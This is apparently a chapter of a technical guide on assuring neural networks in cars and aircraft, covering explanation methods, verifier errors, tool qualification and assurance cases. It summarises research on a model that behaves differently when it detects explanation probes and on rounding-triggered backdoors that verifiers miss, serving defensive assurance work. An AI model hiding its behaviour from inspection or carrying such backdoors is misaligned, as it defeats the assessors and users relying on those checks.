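LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), explains one output at a time. For a photograph, it divides the image into regions, hides random selections of them and records the network's output each time. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to images closer to the original. Each region's score is its coefficient in that formula. The scores depend on how the tool divides the image and what it puts in place of the hidden regions. A street scene with grey patches over the hidden regions is also unlike the training images, so the network may respond to the patches themselves.

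SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Let v(S) be the network's output when the inputs in set S keep their real values and all others take a baseline value, such as black. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S without i, of |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

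The Shapley value of input i is the average change in the output when i is added, over all possible orders of adding the inputs. The values always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. An exact calculation for 50 image regions requires about 10¹⁵ outputs, which would take some 36,000 years at 1,000 per second, so SHAP tools estimate the values from samples or exploit the structure of the model. The values also depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always scores zero, so a pedestrian's black clothing could appear to have contributed nothing to the network's detection.

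Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2017) uses the network's internal values instead of hiding parts of the image. A late layer of an image network contains many small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the output would change with each map, averages that over the map to get a weight α_k, and adds up the weighted maps A_k:

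heat map = ReLU(Σ α_k × A_k)

The ReLU removes areas that count against the output. Many networks shrink the image by a factor of 32 before the layer used for the heat map, so one cell of the map covers 32 by 32 pixels. A child eight pixels wide can fall in the same cell as the edge of a parked van, and the map cannot show which one the network responded to.

Concept-based methods explain a network's output in terms of ideas that people can name. In TCAV (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018), an engineer collects images that show a concept, such as reflective clothing, and others that do not. The tool finds a direction in the network's internal values that separates the two sets, then counts how often a small step in that direction raises the score for "pedestrian". This can show that the network relies on a concept, but only if somebody thought to test for it.

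A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "the network would have detected this person if the coat had been 10% brighter". Engineers can check this by making the change and running the network again. But a search for the smallest change may produce an image that no camera would record, and there are usually many counterfactuals for the same output.

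### Equal scores for different behaviour

Suppose the invented car has two inputs, x1 for the camera and x2 for the radar, and each is 1 if the sensor detects a pedestrian. One design brakes only if both sensors detect a pedestrian (x1 AND x2), and another brakes if either does (x1 OR x2). In this example both sensors detect a pedestrian, so the inputs are (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0).

For AND, adding the camera first leaves the output at 0, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so its average contribution is 0.5. For OR, adding the camera first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so the average is again 0.5. The radar also scores 0.5 in both designs.

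If mud now covers the camera, the OR design still brakes and the AND design does not. The Shapley values are correct for both designs, but they do not show this difference, which matters for safety. LIME has the same problem here. If it weights all four input combinations equally, its linear formula has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 for both designs. Only the constant differs (−0.25 for AND, 0.25 for OR), and a chart of feature scores omits it.

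*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at some questions about behaviour, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. The paper recommends defining the question first and testing it directly. In the example, an engineer could switch off each sensor in turn.

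### Proving which inputs suffice

A formal explanation identifies a set of input features whose values guarantee the output. For a network f and an input x, a set of features S is sufficient if f(x′) = f(x) for every permitted x′ that agrees with x on S. The explanation is minimal if removing any feature from S breaks the guarantee.

This definition distinguishes the two braking designs, so an assessor can see which one tolerates the loss of a sensor. The only minimal sufficient set for AND contains both sensors, whereas for OR either the camera or the radar is sufficient alone.

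Wu, Wu and Barrett (2023) apply the idea to neural networks in *VeriX*. Their tool goes through the pixels one by one and uses a verifier to check whether the output could change if that pixel, and those already left out of the explanation, varied within a stated range. If the verifier proves that the output could not change, the tool leaves the pixel out too. Otherwise it keeps the pixel. They tested the tool on handwritten digits, traffic signs and a network that guides a taxiing aircraft.

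The proof is much stronger than a heat map, but it covers only one image and the permitted changes. The tool may also find a different set if it visits the pixels in a different order. At one second per query, checking the six million numbers in a high-definition frame would take about 70 days. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses fast bounds to discard many inputs together, and obtains smaller explanations in less time on medium-sized and large networks. Even a minimal set can be hard to interpret, because the pixels that are enough to produce the label "pedestrian" may not form a recognisable person.

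### Sanity checks

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one experiment, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. In another, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise their training images, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

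Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps still outlined the object clearly. An edge detector would produce a similar outline without using the network at all. If an applicant submitted such a map as evidence that its network "looks at the pedestrian", the map would show only the pedestrian's outline, not what the network relied on.

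Passing the check is weak evidence for a method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that meaningless random maps easily score well on it. They also found that randomising only the upper layers preserves strong signals from the lower layers, so even a good method's map may change only partly.

Recent results extend these doubts to sparse autoencoders, a newer concept-based tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features for people to name. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the tool to language models with random weights and got features that scored about as high for interpretability as those from trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested the tool on artificial data whose true features they knew. It accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the true features. These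 experiments did not involve camera networks, but they give good reason to distrust any tool when the only evidence for it is that its output makes sense to people. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and ask for measures of stability and faithfulness (whether a score reflects real influence on the output).

### When methods disagree

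Two attribution methods can explain the same output differently without either being wrong. Suppose a network's score for "pedestrian" rises with the brightness of a coat up to a maximum, then stays flat. For a very bright coat, a gradient method gives brightness an attribution of zero, because making the coat slightly brighter or darker would not change the score. SHAP gives brightness a high attribution, because replacing the coat with a black one would change the score a lot.

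In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets. They found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, their order of importance and the direction of their effects. Of 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements in their work. In a separate study, data scientists mostly resolved such disagreements by rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method.

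*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing between explanations by how well the features each one ranks highest can predict the model's output. This is better than choosing the most visually appealing explanation, but a high score does not establish how the model would behave if one of those features changed.

An applicant could also exploit disagreement between explanation methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations could then point to an irrelevant feature. Deliberate deception is probably rare in certification, but choosing a favourable method after seeing the results would be easy. The applicant should agree the method, baseline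 and settings with the assessor beforehand, as it would a fairness metric.

### Whether explanations protect the user

The best-known experiment on whether explanations help people notice a bad model is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. One group of 231 saw AI predictions alone, and the other 226 saw the same predictions with heat maps on the chest X-ray. Everyone saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one, which, for example, predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

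| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps for the biased model highlighted areas that had little to do with the diagnosis, so clinicians could have noticed the problem. Yet explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but clinicians with explanations still did much worse than clinicians with no AI. The participants worked online with written cases, and some might have been more careful with a real patient.

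Studies from 2025 give a more mixed picture. Chanda and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 skin images while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with an AI system that gave explanations in dermatologists' terms than with a standard one. In *The Human Factor in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had clinicians estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations cut it further to 14.3, but this change was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without.

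These results are consistent with each other if explanations can help people use a good model but don't reliably help them notice a bad one. Explanations in professional language may also work better than heat maps. An assessor cannot assume either effect for a new device, particularly since individual users respond so differently.

Comparable evidence for aviation is scarce. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) adds an explanation layer to a system that supports en-route navigation and describes extending it as ongoing work. A teaching case, the Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, makes explainability the assurance goal for an agent that manages simulated London air traffic. An assessor judging either system under EXP-12 would want to know whether controllers reject its bad advice more often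 when they see the explanation.

### Faults that explanations have exposed

Explanation tools have a good record of exposing shortcuts, which are accidental patterns in the training data that a model uses instead of the intended ones. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses accurately. Heat maps showed that it relied on a photographer's tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

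DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar problem in networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Heat maps and generated counterfactual images indicated that the networks relied partly on text markers and other features unrelated to the lungs. Accuracy fell sharply on X-rays from other hospitals. Testing only on X-rays from the original hospitals would have missed the fault, because those images contained the same markers.

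Explanations have also changed people's judgement of a faulty model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its results to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cause. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Snow is easy to see and to recognise as irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested harder cases in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to rely on planted artefacts, then tested attribution methods, concept-based methods and a method that ranks training examples. None was effective when the user did not know what artefact to look for, especially if the artefact was invisible in a heat map, such as a slight blur of the background. Attribution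 methods also sometimes falsely indicated that a network relied on an artefact.

### Claims that an explanation can support

An explanation can support the claim that a network has a particular fault, provided that somebody confirms the fault. If heat maps suggest that the invented detector relies on zebra crossings, engineers can edit the crossings out of the images and count how many pedestrians the detector then misses. That count is the evidence, because the heat map only suggests what to test. One confirmed fault is enough to send the network back for retraining, however well it scored overall.

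An applicant can also claim that an explanation helps people oversee the system if results from a user trial support it. The claim should name the users, the task and the decision that improves. A survey in which pilots say they like the display is not enough, because people can trust an explanation that makes their decisions worse.

No set of explanations can show that a network is free of faults. If the maker draws 1,000 independent images from the operating domain and a reviewer finds no suspicious heat maps, the maker can state with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of images from that domain would produce one. But the network may still have faults that leave the maps looking normal, and the images where it misses a pedestrian may produce no detection to explain. Claims such as "the network bases its decisions only on the pedestrian" or "the network does not use skin tone" therefore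 need direct tests that change the background or compare results across skin-tone groups.

### Testing an explanation with planted errors and users

An assessor can ask the applicant to show that its reviewers can use explanations to find faults that someone else has planted. For example, the maker of a pedestrian detector might train 40 versions of its network, 20 normally and 20 on images in which most pedestrians stand near a yellow road marking. It would first check that the 20 altered networks miss more people when the marking is removed. Reviewers who do not know which networks were altered would then study the explanations and decide which networks to reject.

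Suppose they reject 17 of the 20 faulty networks (85%) and 6 of the 20 normal ones (30%). If one network in ten had such a fault before review, the chance that an accepted network has it is:

(0.1 × 0.15) / (0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.70) = 2.3%

A clean review is useful evidence about faults of this kind, although with only 20 faulty networks the true detection rate could be between about 62% and 97%. For a subtle blur, the reviewers might reject 30% of faulty networks, the same share as of normal ones. A clean review would then leave the chance of a fault unchanged at 10%. The maker should therefore plant several kinds of error, including some that are hard to see, and report the results for each separately. It should not tell the reviewers what kinds to expect.

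A user trial needs to include wrong outputs as well as right ones, because the main purpose of oversight is to catch mistakes. The applicant can randomly assign users to see either the output alone or the output with its explanation. A third group could see the output with a heat map from a different image. If this group accepts the output as readily as the group with the real explanation, the display is probably persuading users without helping them judge whether the output is right.

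Such trials have to be fairly large. Suppose users correct half of the system's errors without explanations, and the applicant hopes explanations will raise that to 60%. The applicant then needs roughly 385 independent decisions on wrong outputs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so the real number is higher. The applicant should also measure how long users take and how often they reject correct advice.

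Investigators need a different trial. The car maker could use a simulator to recreate collisions with known causes, such as a dirty lens, a delayed radar signal or a shortcut in the network. It would then give investigators only the data the car's recorder would have saved and count how often they identify the cause. If they cannot distinguish a dirty lens from a faulty network, the maker needs to record more, perhaps including the camera images.

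## Showing that the tool itself can be trusted

A faulty tool can make an unsafe network look safe. If a verifier reports a false property as proved, or a test script omits some of the children a network failed to detect, the applicant will submit the result in good faith, and an assessor who sees only the result cannot detect the error. Safety standards let the applicant either check the tool's output by other means or qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for the evidence it supplies.

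### How aviation, cars and rail grade tools

Aviation's rules for tools are in DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe), a companion to DO-178C. An applicant must qualify a tool if it replaces, shortens or automates a step required by DO-178C and nobody verifies its output. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the tool's potential impact and on the assurance level of the software it supports (Tan, 2026, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*). TQL-1 is the strictest level.

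| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the product | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-1, a tool needs about as much evidence as level A software. At TQL-5, the applicant can do the work alone by writing down what it needs the tool to do and testing the tool in its own environment. For TQL-4 through the strictest level, TQL-1, the applicant also needs records of how the developers specified and controlled the tool, and research groups seldom keep these.

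Under the car standard ISO 26262, a tool's confidence level depends on whether a fault in the tool could introduce or hide an error, and on how likely the rest of the process is to catch that error. If a fault could do neither, or the process would almost certainly catch the error, the tool gets level 1 and needs no qualification. Levels 2 and 3 apply as detection becomes less likely. At those levels, the applicant can point to experience with the tool, assess how its developers work, validate the tool, or use one built to a safety standard. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) note in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* that certification becomes substantially more expensive without a qualified compiler, because the applicant has more to verify.

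Rail software standards sort tools into classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to the running program. T2 tools, such as test tools, can miss a defect but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, can put a defect into the program.

All three industries are more lenient with tools that only check a system, because such a tool can do harm only by missing an error that already exists. In ordinary software, reviews, traceability and tests could also catch that error, but for a neural network, a single proof or miss rate may be most of the evidence, so the lenient grades are harder to justify.

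### A verifier, a fairness library and an explanation library

The table applies the DO-330 questions to three free tools that an applicant might want to use in an aircraft project.

| | Marabou (verifier) | Fairlearn (fairness) | SHAP (explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What error could it hide? | It reports a false property as proved | It understates the gap between groups | It gives a low score to an input the network relies on |
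| What could check its output? | For a counterexample, running the network; for a proof, a certificate | A separate recount from the same table | A direct test of each suspected fault; little can check a clean result |
| Likely level for level A software | TQL-4 if proofs replace other work, otherwise TQL-5 | None after a full recount, otherwise TQL-5 | None if direct tests supply the evidence; TQL-4 if clean results replace tests |
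| What must the applicant document? | Version, settings, numerical tolerance, supported layers, known bugs | Version, metric, treatment of missing values | Version, baseline, number of samples, random seed |

Fairlearn is the easiest tool to check, because a second engineer can recount 10,000 encounters with a few lines of code. The applicant's own scripts are riskier. For example, the script that prepares the table might leave a blank wherever the network detected nobody, then delete incomplete rows. In a test with 1,000 children, it would delete the rows for all 60 the network missed, and Fairlearn would correctly calculate a miss rate of zero from the remaining 940. The recount therefore has to start from the network's original output.

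SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the actual and baseline outputs. This is a partial check, but a bug that swapped the scores of two inputs would pass it. The applicant can also run SHAP on a simple linear formula, where the right score for each input is its weight times its distance from the baseline, provided the baseline is a single fixed value. Such tests show whether SHAP calculates Shapley values correctly, but even a qualified SHAP would give the camera and radar the same scores whether the car needs both sensors or can work with either one alone.

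### Qualifying the training environment

In objective LM-03 of its Concept Paper, EASA asks the applicant to document "the credit sought from the training environment" and qualify the environment accordingly. EASA suggests no means of compliance for this objective, so the applicant has to work out how to meet it.

A training environment resembles the tools in DO-330's strictest category, because the weights it produces go into the product. But the applicant tests the finished network, so a bug that only makes training less effective will probably show up as a higher miss rate. The dangerous bugs are those that also spoil the test. Suppose the program that divides the data also puts half the test images into the training set, and the network memorises them. A network that misses 3% of new pedestrians would then appear to miss 1.5% and would pass the invented maker's 2% limit. A sensible applicant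 would therefore concentrate on the software that separates the datasets, and check its output with a second program that looks for images in both sets.

LM-03 also matters for a pre-trained network that the applicant buys. EASA allows the applicant to rely on the supplier's documentation, but if that is insufficient, the applicant itself has to meet the objective.

In September 2026 EASA told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA wants it to qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. The statement concerns AI-based tools that approved organisations use, and it does not amend LM-03. The principle is close to DO-330's, but "fully" is a strict condition. A recount of every encounter meets it, but running a trained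 network on a test set does not, because the set only samples the possible inputs. The statement is therefore a poor argument for skipping LM-03.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

The VNN-COMP competition is the best public record of verifiers' mistakes. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, they run the network on the claimed counterexample and accept it if the output violates the property. They therefore detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and they miss any false proof that all the tools agree on.

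Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition in two ways. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property on the organisers' computer. Under the tolerant rule, it also counted if it fell short of a violation by up to a millionth. Wrong answers include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but did not supply it.

| Tool | Properties proved, strict rule | Wrong answers, strict rule | Wrong answers, tolerant rule |
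|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 55 | 437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 0 | 19 |

The tolerant rule reclassified 433 accepted proofs as wrong answers, 382 of them from SobolBox, a one-person entry. Some of these proofs may be correct for the network as a mathematical formula. The organisers introduced the tolerance because they found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another, due to rounding differences. An applicant can avoid such borderline cases by proving a stronger property, for example that the score for "pedestrian" exceeds every other score by at least 0.001 instead of just being higher.

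One problem set does have known answers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it from 100 logic puzzles, 50 of which have a solution, and encoded each as a small network. If a verifier finds all 50 solutions, we can be 95% confident that its false-proof rate on puzzles of that kind is at most 5.8%. The set is useful for finding bugs, but that bound is far too weak to qualify a verifier for a level A function.

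### Networks that exploit rounding

Computers round most calculations, and the result can depend on the number format and the order of operations. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0. In the 64-bit format, the same calculation gives 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to hide backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. They added a neuron that calculates such a sum and connected it so that one result leaves the network's answers unchanged and the other makes them wrong. One backdoor responded to the number format, and others to the order of addition. With one of them, the network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when the same software handled them one at a time.

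The researchers then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. Every configuration missed the backdoor that depends on the number format and the hardest of the three that depend on order. Six also missed the second hardest, and all ten caught the easiest. The hardest never took effect in the eight environments the researchers tried, though other environments could trigger it. Earlier attacks had exploited rounding errors inside the verifier. Here a verifier's result can be correct for the ideal network, which calculates without rounding, but wrong for the network that actually runs. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness and found no verifier that was practically sound.

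An applicant that trains its own network is unlikely to plant a backdoor in it, so these results matter most for networks from outside suppliers. But rounding can cause errors even without sabotage. Szász and colleagues cite work in which just reordering the operations produced inputs that the network got wrong.

The suggested remedy is to make the device predictable. If it always uses the same number format, rounding rule and order of operations, a verifier can follow the same steps and bound the actual result. Fixed-point arithmetic, which many small chips use, also helps because its rounding error has a known limit. Graphics processors are harder to make predictable. EASA notes that some have non-deterministic pipelines and that existing hardware guidance does not account for their peculiarities.

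### From the proved network to the installed one

Rounding is only one difference between the network that engineers verify and the one in the vehicle. After training, they may prune the network by removing weights that matter little, and quantise it by storing the remaining weights with fewer digits. A converter then changes the file format, and a compiler produces code for the chip. The tool used at each step could introduce an error.

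Pruning and quantisation can change the network's behaviour, so EASA's objective LM-06 requires the applicant to assess their effect before verifying the trained network. Under IMP-04, the applicant must identify every later conversion or optimisation and confirm that none changes the network's behaviour beyond an agreed tolerance. IMP-07 requires an analysis of the differences between the training computer and the target device, unless the applicant verifies all the network's properties on the device.

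Aviation companies seldom qualify ordinary compilers, because they test the compiled program instead. Applicants can do the same with a neural network by running the whole test set on the device, as IMP-08 requires. A proof does not transfer to the device as easily, because the verifier analyses a mathematical description of the network, not the device itself.

The applicant can make the connection with two proofs. Suppose that, for every image in a set, the trained network's score for "pedestrian" exceeds its score for "background" by at least m. Suppose also that converting and installing the network changes each score by at most δ. In the worst case, the pedestrian score falls by δ and the background score rises by δ, so:

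installed margin ≥ m − 2δ

If m is 0.10 and δ is 0.03, the installed network keeps a margin of at least 0.04, so the first proof also applies to it. If δ is 0.06, the first proof no longer applies. The limit δ must hold for every image in the set. If the applicant has only compared the two versions on test images, the largest difference it found is a measurement rather than a proven limit, so the conclusion about the installed network is unproven.

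### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier is too large and too heavily optimised to prove correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the verifier writes its proof as a certificate and a much simpler program checks it. If the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier may produce a certificate that fails the check, but it cannot make a false property pass.

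The small network from the earlier example shows what a certificate contains. Its output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1, and the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier splits the problem at x = 0. When x is at least 0, y = x, so y − x = 0. A counterexample would need y above 1.5 with x at most 1, so y − x would be greater than 0.5, which is a contradiction. When x is at most 0, y = −x, so y + x = 0, but a counterexample would make y + x greater than 0.5. The certificate records the split and the contradiction in each half. The checker confirms that the halves cover every x and repeats the arithmetic, without doing any search.

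For each case, a Marabou certificate lists a multiplier for each equation that describes the network. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding the results gives an equation that cannot hold within the variables' limits. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

The time and memory a proof takes depend mainly on the number of cases. Isac, Barrett and colleagues, who added certificates to Marabou in 2022, reported minimal overhead on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. But *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the number of splits, and so the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. At 300 eight-byte multipliers per case, a proof with a million cases would take up 2.4 GB. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*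 (2025) tests ways of shrinking these proofs, and allows up to five hours and 16 GB of memory for its larger networks, including ACAS Xu. Five hours is a limit rather than a measured time, but the competition's limit for an ACAS Xu problem is 116 seconds.

Checking a proof can be quick. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), Marabou's own checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof on average. But this checker is part of Marabou and uses rounded arithmetic, so it is not fully independent. The paper therefore presents a new checker written in Imandra, a language in which engineers can both run a program and prove facts about it. It also proves the core of the new checker sound. The new checker accepted the same proofs as Marabou's.

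An applicant that uses such a checker still has to show that the checker received the right network and the right property. The applicant may also have to give up some of Marabou's features, since *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that certificates worked with only some of them. VNN-COMP does not require certificates yet, though Kaulen and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. For now, a certificate is most practical for a small network with few inputs. It covers only the ideal network, so the applicant still has to account for rounding on the device.

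### Cheaper proofs for ordinary software

The conventional parts of an AI system can also be proved correct, and these proofs are starting to take less work. NASA uses a tool called Copilot to turn descriptions of run-time monitors into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that checks each translation instead of proving the whole compiler correct. It tries to prove that a monitor's description and its code always give the same outputs for the same inputs. Proving a whole compiler correct has tended to take several people several years, but this project took just under a year. It also exposed several bugs in Copilot, including one where the code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. The proof cannot show that the engineers described the right monitor.

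The hypothetical car maker could seek similar proofs for its brake controller, its monitors and perhaps a certificate checker. It could also prove that the code running its camera network never crashes. But that proof would not show that the network detects pedestrians, because it would hold even if the network's weights were random.

### Evidence written by AI

Applicants also use language models to draft requirements, tests, code and hazard analyses. Assessors have good reason to want these drafts checked, because a fluent draft can contain a made-up test result or leave out a hazard. Andreasyan and colleagues consider this risk unacceptable in certification and propose linking each draft to a database that connects requirements, tests and clauses of the standard. They have not tested the proposal. The database could show that a cited test does not exist, but probably not that a real test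 is irrelevant to the claim.

The checker should be unlikely to make the same mistake as the author. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* recommends against using AI both to write requirements and to validate them. If AI drafts them, people or a sufficiently different tool should check them. A second language model may not be different enough. Tan cites a study of more than 350 models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different companies.

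Where a requirement is precise enough, a conventional program can check it. In Tan's trial, AI wrote a program that generates the geometry of part of a wing spar, and the result passed all 23 automated checks on the first attempt. Established software then calculated the stresses. Some were within their limits, but engineers lacked evidence that a finer calculation grid would give the same answer. Under Tan's rules, which were fixed before the run, these results did not count as passes and were referred to an engineer.

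Automated checks can also miss a requirement that nobody specified. A program might confirm that a part has the right thickness everywhere without detecting that the drawing leaves no room for a mechanic's hand. Human review has limits too. Tan points out that a signature records that someone accepted the work but not that it is correct. For a hazard analysis, the applicant could ask engineers to list the hazards before they see the AI's draft. If they find four that the draft omits, the draft has probably missed others too.

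Formal guidance on AI tools is still developing. Thales wants a qualification standard for them similar to ED-215. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, points to ISO 22440, a draft standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Waller lists "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate part of EASA's 2024 to 2027 programme. Until such guidance is in force, the applicant should agree with the assessor beforehand which documents AI may draft and how someone will check each one.

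## Combining the evidence and judging it

Good test results, valid proofs and a working monitor can still fail to show that a product is safe, because they may apply to different versions of the network or all leave out the same dangerous condition. An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims to evidence and states its assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby use "assurance" only for a justified claim that failures will stay below some limit. By that definition, making a network more reliable counts as assurance only if someone connects the work to such a claim.

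### How a case fits together

The hypothetical car maker's top claim is that its automatic brake fails to react to a pedestrian in at most 0.1% of encounters in the operating domain. It fails only if the camera network and the radar both miss the pedestrian, or if a later step goes wrong. The maker therefore divides the top claim into sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
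|---|---|---|---|
| The camera network misses at most 2% of pedestrians | 1,000 test encounters with no more than 12 misses | The test resembles customers' driving | Customers may drive more at night |
| Of those pedestrians, the radar misses at most 5% | Paired tests of both sensors | Dummies reflect radar as people do | In heavy rain, the radar missed 30% |
| The installed network behaves like the tested one | The full test set, run on the car's chip | Every car has the same chip and compiler | The supplier may change the compiler |
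| The brakes respond within 0.3 seconds of a detection | Conventional software assurance | Owners maintain their brakes | Worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance |

The doubt about heavy rain defeats the second sub-claim, so the maker has to do more than record it. It has to either improve one of the sensors, or exclude heavy rain from the operating domain and show that the car still responds safely in heavy rain.

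Combining claims also lowers confidence. If the maker is 95% confident in each of the first two sub-claims, it can be only 90% confident that both are true, because each has a 5% chance of being wrong. It needs 97.5% confidence in each to have 95% confidence overall. The shortest test of the camera claim then grows from 149 encounters without a miss to 183. This calculation leaves out the assumptions, which are often the weaker part of the case.

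Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to draw such an argument. Claims appear as "goals", the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller ones as "strategies", and evidence as "solutions". Context, assumptions and justifications are shown beside the goals they affect. An assessor can trace each goal down to its evidence and find goals that have none. But GSN has no rule that would catch a bad inference, even in a tidy diagram.

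Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2020, is stricter about the inferences. It restricts arguments to a few standard kinds of step and requires a reason why each step is valid. The case also includes doubts, called "defeaters". The applicant records each one and either answers it with evidence or explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The aim is a case in which no known doubt could still change the decision.

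Templates save applicants from inventing the structure of a safety case each time. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify claims, arguments and evidence, and combine them into reusable patterns. One pattern covers systems that keep changing. Another covers systems for which nobody knows the right answers, so the argument has to compare them with what people already use. The worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, and the paper focuses mainly on generative AI. The maker of a pedestrian detector has labelled images and a fixed network, so the pattern for updates is probably the most useful.

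An applicant can also work through a list of objectives. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues built a certification scheme from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents, and identified 95 technical methods for checking AI models. The scheme has 139 objectives, of which 62 concern human oversight and two concern safety, and it does not cover fairness yet. They also observe that most assessment toolboxes were developed separately from certification, so it isn't clear how well they suit it. A list like this helps an applicant avoid forgetting something, but it does not show whether meeting all 139 objectives would make a particular product safe.

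### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies seldom publish their assurance cases, but one is available for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the code, the data and the whole argument, which follows the AMLAS method and consists of 34 documents.

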